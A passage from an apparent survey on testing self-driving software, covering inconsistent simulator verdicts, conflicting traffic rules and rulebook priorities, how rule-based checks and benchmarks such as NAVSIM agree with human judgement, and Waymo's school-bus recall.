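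Failures can be as rare as inconsistent verdicts. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports a rate of inconsistent verdicts of at most 5%, and 2.5% of the runs by Kim and colleagues failed. The two studies used different simulators, so their figures cannot be combined, but a tester with similar rates could not assume that a single failed run would fail again.

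The usual remedy is to repeat the test. Sun and colleagues ran every LawBreaker case at least three times to make sure that it was reproducible, though they accept that the simulator may still have caused some of the problems. Repetition can also lead testers to reject real bugs. If a bug appears in half of all runs, a tester who requires it to appear in three out of three will discard it seven times in eight.

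*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes faults peculiar to one simulator, but can also remove a real fault that only one simulator models well enough to reveal.

Simple checks can raise false alarms even in a perfect simulator. *SimADFuzz* (2024), another tool for testing driving software, reports a car as stuck if it stands still for too long, but notes that a traffic jam can also hold a car in place. Its speeding check reports a car only if it stays above the limit for a set time.

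### When the settings are at fault

A car can also break a rule because someone chose a bad setting. DriveFuzz traced two of its 30 driving bugs to this cause. Autoware steers towards a point some distance ahead on its planned path. The default minimum distance was too long, so the car cut the corner and drove over the kerb in a sharp right turn at low speed. The Behavior Agent's poorly tuned controller made the car swing too wide in turns.

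Settings mattered more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, who classify four of their 15 root causes at least partly as configuration errors. These four produced 186 of the 520 failures, or 36%. The team marks only these four as fixable.

In one of them, Apollo had to cross several lanes to reach its destination. It allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. The limit is half the width of each lane plus a margin of 0.3 metres:

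3.5/2 + 3.5/2 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres.

The measured distance was 3.88 metres, and this difference of 8 centimetres stopped Apollo from changing lanes. Apollo gave no warning that it could not follow the route. This caused 50 failures. An error in the map may have contributed, since the centres of two adjoining 3.5-metre-wide lanes should be 3.5 metres apart.

Such a failure reflects a real fault if the bad setting is a default supplied with the software, because other users will have the same setting. If the tester's own map or installation introduced the error, the failure is an artefact and is weak evidence of how the software would drive elsewhere.

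### Are violations specific enough to repair?

A useful violation report should help someone correct the car's behaviour. Sun and colleagues tested this with FixDrive, which uses the robustness value to find the moment in a recorded run when the car breaks the rule, and the slightly earlier moment when the robustness first falls below a chosen threshold. FixDrive gives a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, a picture of each moment and the text of the rule. The model then writes a short instruction for Apollo, such as to keep a longer distance when another vehicle is close.

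The team used eight scenarios in which Apollo 9.0 failed in at least 80% of runs. Five involved traffic laws, two involved collisions, and in one the car got stuck. The model tried to repair each failure 20 times. Its success rate ranged from 15% for the stuck car to 100% for a red-light violation and for speeding in bad weather. For the two collisions it was 30% and 50%. In every scenario, the repair that succeeded most often then passed all its repeat tests. Each attempt cost about $0.08 and took less than 15 minutes.

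FixDrive worked better when it used the earlier moment. It found a repair for all eight scenarios within ten attempts with a threshold of 15, but for only four with a threshold of 1, because the picture then showed the car too late to see what had gone wrong. It also did worse in seven of the eight scenarios when it was given text descriptions instead of pictures.

A repair could solve one problem and create another, so the team tested the repairs on 269 standard Apollo scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. This is reassuring, but the repairs adjust Apollo's driving settings and don't fix any underlying bug in the code.

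The experiment suggests that a violation report can contain enough information for a repair, but eight scenarios are too few to show that rule violations are easier to repair than collisions. The team also used the same formulas to find the violations and judge the repairs. If a formula wrongly forbids a car from waiting at a green light, a repair that makes the car drive off will count as a success.

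## What should a check say when rules conflict or allow exceptions?

Checking each rule separately gives no overall verdict when a car can obey one rule only by breaking another. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. One rule forbids collisions and another forbids crossing the line, so the car breaks a rule whether it drives straight on or passes the lorry. Waiting breaks neither, so a check that requires both rules to hold accepts only a car that waits, even if the lorry never moves.

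The same check would accept a car that never left its parking space, because a stationary car can't break most prohibitions. Like a collision check, a set of prohibitions therefore needs a requirement of progress alongside it, such as

eventually, before the run ends, the car is in its target area.

With this rule added, waiting behind the lorry also fails, and the car has no acceptable option left.

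In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with 19 rules, which include making progress, staying near the centre of the lane and accelerating gently. They ran two driving programs in simulation and used a search tool to look for violations. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule. A check that required all 19 would reject most of these runs and would not distinguish a jerky stop from a collision.

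### Weights and priorities

When rules conflict, a tester can measure how badly a run violates each rule and combine the results. A weighted sum multiplies each violation by a number reflecting the rule's importance and adds them up. A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares two runs on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

Suppose the lorry's driver is standing in the road beside it. The car's rules, most important first, are to stay at least a metre from people, stay on its own side of the line, and avoid delay. The car can squeeze past at once, or wait for the driver to climb back in and then pass with more room.

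| Option | Too close to the person by (m) | Over the line by (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait, then pass | 0 | 1.0 | 40 |

With weights of 100, 10 and 1, passing at once scores 20 + 5 + 0 = 25, and waiting scores 0 + 10 + 40 = 50. Lower is better, so passing at once ranks first under the weighted sum. Waiting ranks first under the priority order, because only waiting keeps the full distance from the person.

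If the first weight were above 225, waiting would also score better under the weighted sum. But if the driver took 90 seconds to climb back in, the weight would have to exceed 475. Delay has no upper limit, so no fixed weight protects the person in every case. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, likewise object that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

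Strict priority also has a weakness, because a trivial difference on the top rule can outweigh any difference on the rules below it. In an example from the same paper, one option has a violation of 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower one, and another has 3.006 and 2. The first option ranks first, although its violation is 50 times larger on the lower rule and only 0.001 smaller on the higher one.

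### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible system that they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, where 0 means full compliance and higher numbers mean worse violations. Unlike the robustness value, this number is the same whether an outcome obeys the rule narrowly or by a wide margin. The scale can reflect harm. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a slower impact counts as a less serious violation.

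A rulebook also ranks the rules, but it can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may be worse than y on some rule only if it is better on a more important one.

Two rules in a rulebook can have different ranks, equal rank or no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals, staying on the drivable area ranks equally with respecting the lane's direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are not ranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. Under the 2019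 definition, though, equal rank doesn't by itself allow a trade-off. If one outcome is better on the first of two equally ranked rules and another is better on the second, neither is preferred until somebody chooses weights and merges the rules.

Censi and colleagues apply a rulebook to a blocked lane with four possible paths:

| Path | Stuck behind obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
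|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not getting stuck is the most important rule and path length the least important. Lane keeping and clearance fall between them and are not ranked against each other. Paths b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. Neither b nor c beats the other, so a check based on this rulebook should accept both. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c becomes the best path, and with the opposite ranking b does. When the company's planner had to pass a stationary vehicle, it crossed the lane boundary if clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane if lane keeping did.

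Censi and colleagues leave some rules unranked so that developers are free to choose where the specification sets no priority. A tester using such a partial ranking will raise fewer false alarms, but may accept a path that a more complete ranking would rule out.

### From a ranking to a verdict

A rulebook compares outcomes, but a test oracle has to accept or reject a single run. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses a search to reach that verdict. A run that breaks no rule passes. Otherwise, a program looks for another path the car could have driven, and the run fails if it finds one with less serious violations. This version of the rulebook requires every pair of rules to be ranked.

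For the broken-down lorry, the verdict then depends on how the rules are ranked. If making progress ranks above staying behind the solid line, the check accepts a car that overtakes safely and fails one that waits forever. The opposite ranking reverses both verdicts.

This method never rejects a car for failing to do the impossible, but it can be harsh. An earlier version, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), concedes that a run fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. The search is also given everyone else's movements in advance, so the check may fault a car for not choosing a path that looked dangerous at the time. And if the search misses a better path, the check will accept a run it should reject.

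### Minimum violation as a single number

Halder and colleagues designed a planner that looks for the path with the least serious violations under a strict priority order. It takes rules in signal temporal logic and gives each a cost of

c = −min(0, ρ),

where ρ is the robustness value. The cost is zero if the path obeys the rule and otherwise equals the size of the violation. The planner then sorts each cost into a numbered band. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same band, with 10 km/h in a higher one. Finally, it combines the band numbers into one whole number, giving more important rules the higher binary digits.

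The paper's main example is a broken-down vehicle, with collision avoidance ranked first, progress second and lane keeping third. The collision band is 0 or 1, the progress band runs from 0 to 6 and the lane band from 0 to 3. The score is

s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
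| a: passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e: stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

*Values from Halder and colleagues.*

The progress and lane bands together add at most 24 + 3 = 27 to the score, so they can never outweigh a collision, which adds 32. The weighted sum always preserves the priority order because every band has an upper limit.

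The bands also stop tiny differences from deciding the result. Path c makes slightly more progress than path a, so comparing their exact costs would rank c above a. But their progress costs fall in the same band, and a ranks higher because it stays closer to its lane. A tiny difference can still decide the result if the two costs fall on opposite sides of a band's edge.

Halder and colleagues also had to change the robustness value. The usual version is based on the worst moment, so it can't distinguish path a from path b, which go equally far over the line. Their version also depends on how long the violation lasts.

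The team tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a path, compared with 4.9 seconds for a standard method that optimizes the rules one at a time. The standard method found no usable path in 51.3% of scenarios, which may be partly because the team's own version of it threw away any candidate path that did worse on a more important rule. Where both methods succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

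These experiments measure how well the planner follows a given ranking of rules, not whether the ranking is sensible. The paper uses two rankings that seem to disagree about the broken-down vehicle. In the example, progress ranks above lane keeping. In the list of 12 rules, lane keeping is sixth and keeping to a schedule is last, and the rule about maintaining traffic flow doesn't apply behind a slow vehicle. Taken literally, the longer list favours waiting, assuming the car's planned route follows its own lane.

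### Encoding exceptions

A tester can write an exception into the rule itself:

always (solid line and not (stalled vehicle ahead and way clear) ⇒ car does not cross the line).

Listing exceptions works when there are only a few, but Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often impractical to list every combination of circumstances in which rules conflict. Manas and colleagues instead keep the basic rule and add exceptions in separate layers. If a car crosses a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, the check can record that the car broke the basic rule but had a justification. The exception in their example applies only if the driver acts "with caution", so somebody still has to define caution.

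Defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can override the conclusion of a weaker one, handles exceptions in a similar way. One paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses it for overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. In the lorry example, one rule would forbid crossing a solid line, another would permit crossing to pass a stalled vehicle, and a separate statement would make the permission stronger. A car that crosses would then have done nothing wrong, whereas under a rulebook it would still have committed a violation, even though it had no better option. This difference matters if the check is meant to report whether the car broke the law.

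Emergency vehicles create two kinds of exception. The first applies to other vehicles, which have to make way. Halder and colleagues include a rule that requires the car to pull aside and slow down when an ambulance is close. The rule ranks third, below the car's physical limits and collision avoidance but above lane keeping, so the car may leave its lane to obey it. At a simulated junction, the car did so and then returned to its lane. The second applies when the tested vehicle is itself an ambulance on duty. Chang and colleagues suggest ranking progress above the rules about road layout in that case, so that the ambulance can temporarily drive against traffic.

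In many countries, a police officer's directions override the traffic lights. A tester can easily write a rule that gives the officer's signal priority over the light. Defining when an officer has signalled is harder, because a program must recognise the gesture and know that the person has authority. A simulator can record when its virtual officer signals, which avoids this problem, but a check on a real road has no such record.

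Necessity is a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent greater harm. To apply it, a check has to compare the harms and search for alternatives to establish that the car had no lawful way to avoid them. If the search starts too late, it would excuse an emergency that the car created. The same problem arises when deciding whether a collision was avoidable.

Drivers also rely on tolerances that the law doesn't state. Manas and colleagues cite a proposal to let cars exceed the speed limit by up to 5%, to match how police enforce it. This would resolve only small conflicts between the limit and the speed of traffic. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, and either speed might increase the risk of an accident. A 5% tolerance would allow only about 68 mph.

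### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They thought every priority except the top one, human safety, was open to discussion. The company's software used about 15 rules, but the team estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

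A regulator could publish a short rulebook that leaves some pairs of rules unranked and let each manufacturer complete it. Censi and colleagues allow a manufacturer to rank those pairs, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules below all the existing ones. They proved that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook.

One of their experiments shows why the public might want a say. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way,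 and the impact speed was higher. A manufacturer worried about liability has a reason to choose the second ranking, even though it makes the impact worse.

Fixed public priorities would also hold every manufacturer's cars to the same standard. If a car crossed a line to avoid a collision, an investigator could compare that decision with a published ranking instead of one the manufacturer chose privately.

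The main objection to a fixed order of rules is that the right order depends on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to predictable behaviour at busy junctions, and to keeping a distance when the car's brakes are failing. Orders tuned to individual scenarios agreed with people's preferences about 85% of the time, compared with 81% for one fixed order. However, the team tuned them on the same preferences it used to score them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A regulator could partly meet this objection by publishing different orders for different situations, but would then need rules for deciding which situation a car is in.

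Even an agreed order of priority among rules can leave important choices open. In an example from Wongpiromsarn, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below them. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will step into the road and be hit. Slowing gently raises the chance to 1%, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross, but it makes the impact less severe. Braking to a stop or moving a metre out of the lane avoids a collision.

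If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. If it isn't, the car should stop or move over, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane. A limit on the worst possible impact, set between the severities of the two collisions, would instead favour slowing gently. All four actions are consistent with the same order of priorities, so a regulator who published only that order would leave each manufacturer to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable.

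## How well do rule verdicts agree with human judgement?

Even when people agree on how to rank the rules, a check can reject driving that most people would call sensible or accept driving they would call dangerous. Researchers have tried to find out how often this happens by running formal rules on recordings of ordinary traffic and by asking people to judge individual drives.

### Ordinary drivers under formal rules

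In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway law into formulas, using court decisions and legal commentary to fill in the details. They checked more than 2,500 vehicles against these formulas, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for only a few seconds.

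| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 99.79% |
| Don't stop; don't turn or reverse; form an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

*Results from Maierhofer and colleagues.*

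The 100% scores carry little information, because the situations that could have led to those violations never came up in the recordings. The low scores for distance and speed are more interesting, and their meaning depends on the formulas. The safe distance is

d = v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v_r × t,

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, b_r and b_f are their strongest braking, and t is the rear driver's reaction time. The team set the braking to 10 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the front one, and the reaction time to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres.

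That requirement is very lenient. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit an automated car, but a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human's, would require a gap of 32 metres. A person who follows at less than 11 metres at that speed is driving dangerously by almost any standard.

The formula requires a much larger gap when the rear vehicle is faster. A car at 36 m/s approaching a lorry at 22 m/s needs a gap of about 53 metres, and a driver who is about to overtake may well come closer than that before pulling out. The formula also treats two vehicles as sharing a lane while any part of each is in it, so an overtaking car counts as a follower until it has completely left the lorry's lane. The 37% of vehicles that broke the rule at least momentarily could include tailgaters and people overtaking normally, and the published figures don't separate them.

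The speed rule also gives different cases the same verdict. It includes the general 80 km/h limit for lorries, so a lorry at 82 km/h fails just as a car at 160 km/h in a 120 km/h zone does.

Most vehicles (63.4%) broke at least one rule, so a small group of reckless drivers cannot explain these results. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, which means at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one.

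Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, using Waymo recordings from six American cities. Their distance rule was the three-second rule recommended to American drivers, which requires 90 metres at 30 m/s, eight times as much as the German formula. They scored each driver by the share of the required distance kept, so a 24-metre gap where the rule requires 30 metres scores 0.8. The average score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance throughout, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75.

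For speed, the score was the limit divided by the driver's speed, with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.967, and more than 60% of the scores showed full compliance. Almost none were below 0.75, which corresponds to driving a third above the limit, or about 67 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Bogdoll and colleagues interpret 0.75 as 25% above the limit, which doesn't match their formula. They excluded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, so these figures describe drivers who were fairly free to choose their speed.

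Some of the violations were not real. The lowest distance scores came partly from recording errors in which the boxes around two detected vehicles overlapped.

The violation rate also depends on the chosen parameter values. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* applied another safe-distance model to selected traffic scenarios and found that violations were "not frequent" with the vehicle parameters and response times it used.

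### Faulty drivers or faulty formulas?

A high violation rate doesn't show whether the rule or the driving is wrong. If a third of drivers break a distance rule, the rule may be unrealistic, or those drivers may be following too closely.

Bogdoll and colleagues argue that automated cars need to know how people bend the rules, because ignoring this can disturb the flow of traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues in effect reply that strict compliance needn't disturb traffic, since automated cars react faster than people. That argument works for following distance, because a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can keep the German formula's 11 metres without leaving a gap that annoys other drivers. It doesn't work for speed limits, because a car driving at the limit among faster traffic is just as slow however quickly it reacts.

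The evidence counts mainly against the drivers in steady motorway following, but mainly against the formula in overtaking, because the formula doesn't take into account that the driver is about to leave the lane.

### Choosing measures by asking people

Another approach is to use human ratings to choose what an oracle should measure. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, collected 126 measures that researchers had used to assess human drivers. They then had people judge automated driving and calculated how closely each measure followed those judgements.

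Even a strong correlation with human ratings doesn't show where to set a measure's pass mark, such as how much jerkiness in steering is too much. *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, a keynote talk by Jahangirova, explains that the team turned the best measures into oracles using mutation testing, in which testers deliberately introduce small faults and see which ones an oracle detects. This provides examples of driving by a faulty system, but an altered system can still drive acceptably, so an oracle that detects the alterations won't necessarily identify bad driving.

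### Comparing drives in pairs

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) directly measured how well a rulebook agreed with people. They created 92 simulated traffic situations and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of the same situation and picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. The team used these choices to score each drive, and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer.

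Experts who had not seen the data wrote a rulebook with 14 ranked rules. It left 118 pairs undecided and agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the rest, only slightly below the median annotator's 84.1%.

This comparison makes the rulebook look slightly better than it is, because when people disagree, it is often over close calls. The table groups the pairs by how the annotators voted. The accuracy figures are for the rulebook combined with a small decision tree, which decided the pairs that the rulebook could not.

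| Split of the votes | Pairs | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 or closer | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60–40 to 70–30 | 146 | 66.2% |
| 70–30 to 80–20 | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80–20 to 90–10 | 268 | 75.4% |
| Beyond 90–10 | 763 | 86.8% |

*Results from Helou and colleagues, with their agreement scores converted to vote splits.*

The rules gave the opposite answer for about 13% of the pairs on which people were almost unanimous, or roughly 100 pairs, so differences in taste can't explain these errors.

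Some of the disagreements came from badly chosen thresholds. In one pair, a car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian on the pavement, and another stayed in its lane. The rulebook penalised the second car for passing too close, but all 14 annotators preferred it. The rule about pedestrians in the road gave too little weight to speed. It ranked a fast car above a much slower one that passed closer, and 33 of 34 annotators disagreed. The team also found missing rules, including one for giving way to people on a crosswalk.

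Other errors came from the strict order of priorities. In one pair, the first car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the second violation as worse, but all the annotators preferred the second car.

A model trained on people's choices can avoid such errors but make worse ones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used the same 14 violation scores and agreed with the crowd on 82.3% of pairs. But in a pair where one car hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle, it ranked the car that hit the pedestrian higher. Of the 34 annotators, 29 chose the other car, which the rulebook also ranked higher. Average agreement gives this error the same weight as a misjudged gap beside a parked car, so the method with the higher score isn't necessarily the better safety check.

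Pairwise choices also show only which of two drives people prefer, whereas an oracle's main purpose is to determine whether a drive is acceptable. Both drives in a pair may be unacceptable. The average drive in this collection broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none.

### Waiving violations that a human also committed

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving systems, uses a human driver to correct its rule checks. A system receives camera images from a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds, which a simplified simulation then plays out. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version, whose score has the form

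score = (product of four penalty terms) × (weighted average of five other terms).

The penalty terms cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

Suppose a system enters the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry and scores 0 for driving direction. The product is then 0, and so is the whole score, however well the system did otherwise. To prevent this, the benchmark applies a filter to every term, which *Latent-WAM++* (2026) writes out as follows:

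filtered term = 1 if the human driver scored 0, and the system's own score otherwise.

If the human driver in the recording also passed the lorry and scored 0 for direction, the system gets full marks for that term. This filter changes the score less for the averaged terms. A system that fails only lane keeping scores 14/16, or 0.875, which the filter would raise to 1.

Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to avoid penalising justified manoeuvres and violations caused only by label errors. It does both, but it compares only scores for the same scene. If the human spends one second in the oncoming lane, the filter can waive the penalty for a system that stays there for all four. It gives no waiver to a system that safely passes a lorry the human happened to wait behind. As written, the formula also gives no waiver when the human received a half mark, which the direction term allows.

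The team acknowledges that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". It also warns that switching the filter on or off can change the results. *DriveFuture* (2026) therefore separates scores calculated before a correction to the filter from those calculated after it.

*Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that the recorded human driver scored 94.8 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, which had no such filter. The human lost points almost entirely on progress. A system that scored 96 would have outscored the human, but perhaps only because it drove further in four seconds.

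Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of their score with results from a closed-loop simulator and found a correlation of 0.89 across 83 driving programs. But the simulator's score is also a formula based on collisions, progress and similar terms, so the correlation shows that two sets of rules agree and is little evidence that either agrees with people.

### Asking people about low scores

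*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, compared NAVSIM's rules with human judgement. The researchers selected clips of human driving that scored badly on the rules and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators labelled only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second clips as failures, so most of the low scores were false alarms.

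The clips also suggest how often NAVSIM's filter would be wrong. A human was driving in all of them, so the filter would waive any term on which that human scored 0. People would agree with the waiver in most cases, but in perhaps one clip in seven it would excuse driving that they consider a failure. This estimate is rough because the recordings are not the ones NAVSIM uses and a low score is not always 0.

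The team measured how well the rule score separated reasonable driving from failures on a test set of 1,083 clips. When one clip of each kind was drawn at random, the reasonable one scored higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A pass mark of 0.7 gave the right verdict for 67% of clips, and a pass mark of 0.9 did so for only 44%. Accepting every clip would have been right for 77%.

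The team picked these clips because human drivers scored badly in them, so the rules may agree with people much better on ordinary driving. The study also can't show how often bad driving gets a high score, because the team's search excluded such driving.

A second test used 862 pairs of planned paths. A language model chose the better path in each pair, people verified the choices, and the team removed unclear cases. The rule score picked the preferred path in 56.5% of pairs, while choosing whichever path was closer to the one the human had driven picked it in 70.5%. This weakens the case for preferring rules to imitation, although it doesn't show that distance is a good measure for unusual situations.

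The team's own method uses a vision-language model to decide which rules matter in a given scene, then calculates the score from those rules alone. It picked the preferred path in 82.8% of pairs. The trouble with the original score therefore seems to come more from applying every rule in every scene than from how the individual rules measure distances and speeds.

### Scoring by rated paths

The Waymo dataset of rare situations uses human ratings instead of traffic formulas as the standard for scoring a system. The raters still follow rules set by Xu and colleagues. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and they can deduct more if a path has several faults. A path whose only fault is breaking one traffic law therefore scores 8 out of 10. The team treats 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so a path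 can be rated well even if it is illegal.

A system gets the full rating of a path if its own plan stays close enough to it after three and five seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, "close enough" after five seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. The limits after three seconds are 1 metre and 4 metres, and all of them shrink by up to half at lower speeds. Outside these limits, the credit is

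rating × 0.1^(e − 1),

where e is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit.

Suppose that after three seconds a plan matches a path rated 8, but after five seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side of that path. This error is 1.5 times the 1.8-metre limit, so the credit falls to 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5. If no other rated path is closer, the final score is the average of 8 and 2.5, or about 5.3.

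The calculation doesn't include the positions of obstacles, so a plan that ends 1.7 metres to the side of a perfect path can score 10 even if a parked car is in the way. A good plan gets a low score if it resembles none of the three rated paths. The lowest possible score is 4, which a system gets for turning right where all three rated paths turn left. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 also gets 4, so the score can't distinguish the worst-rated driving from driving that nobody rated.

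Xu and colleagues tested the score by checking whether it rose when they improved a model. Training on rare situations, using more cameras and sampling several answers raised it from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, since nobody asked new raters whether the higher-scoring plans were better.

The best systems also have similar scores. Poutine, an entry in the 2025 competition, scored 7.986. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the hidden-test scores of the ten best published methods, including FROST-Drive at 7.856 and SimWAM at 7.84. These two differ by 0.016, far less than the one point a rater deducts for needless braking.

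### How reliable is the human standard?

How much such gaps mean depends on how consistently people rate the same path. Xu and colleagues don't report how well their raters agreed. The only detailed evidence here comes from Helou and colleagues, whose annotators split 60–40 or closer on 11% of pairs. A single right answer for these pairs is largely an artefact of counting votes, so a check could report them as undecided.

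People also judge from limited or misleading information. Helou and colleagues note that annotators find speed and comfort hard to judge from a simulation, and that their videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Waymo's raters, by contrast, can see how the recorded traffic moved afterwards, so they may forgive a risky path because a pedestrian who might have stepped into the road never did.

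Common bad habits can pass a human standard, just as they can pass thresholds taken from recorded drivers. A filter like NAVSIM's would waive the distance rule for 37% of vehicles in the German motorway recordings, including every one that was tailgating at a steady speed. Asking annotators instead of copying drivers helps only if the annotators don't share the habit. People who regularly drive one second behind the car in front may see nothing wrong with a clip of someone else doing so.

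The filter records only that the human broke the rule, so it can't separate violations made out of habit from those made for a good reason. Sun, Xie and colleagues asked their annotators to add a short written justification to each verdict. A tester can check a reason such as "passing a construction zone" against the scene, and refuse a waiver when the only justification is that other drivers do the same.

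## What have vehicles on public roads shown about missing and misapplied rules?

Vehicles already in service have broken traffic rules too, and official records of four American cases show roughly what the software did. The federal regulator in all four was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates suspected safety defects and can press a company to recall its vehicles. A recall for a software defect usually just means a software update.

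### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm is back in. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would move off to clear the way.

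No car hit anything, so a collision oracle would have accepted every run. A check modelled on the stop-sign rule would also have accepted many of them, because it requires only that the car stopped at some point. The rule has to last as long as the bus's signals do:

always (bus ahead is showing its stop signals ⇒ car does not pass the bus).

Both of the car's duties were sensible, but the software put them in the wrong order. A Waymo recall in June 2026 had a partly similar cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), some cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they either failed to recognise the zone or were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards.

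The school-bus problem became public through a news report. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October with this one incident on file. The investigators thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

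Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that its cars were passing buses more often. They finished updating the fleet on 17 November so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying put. The formal recall on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, issued over about seven weeks.

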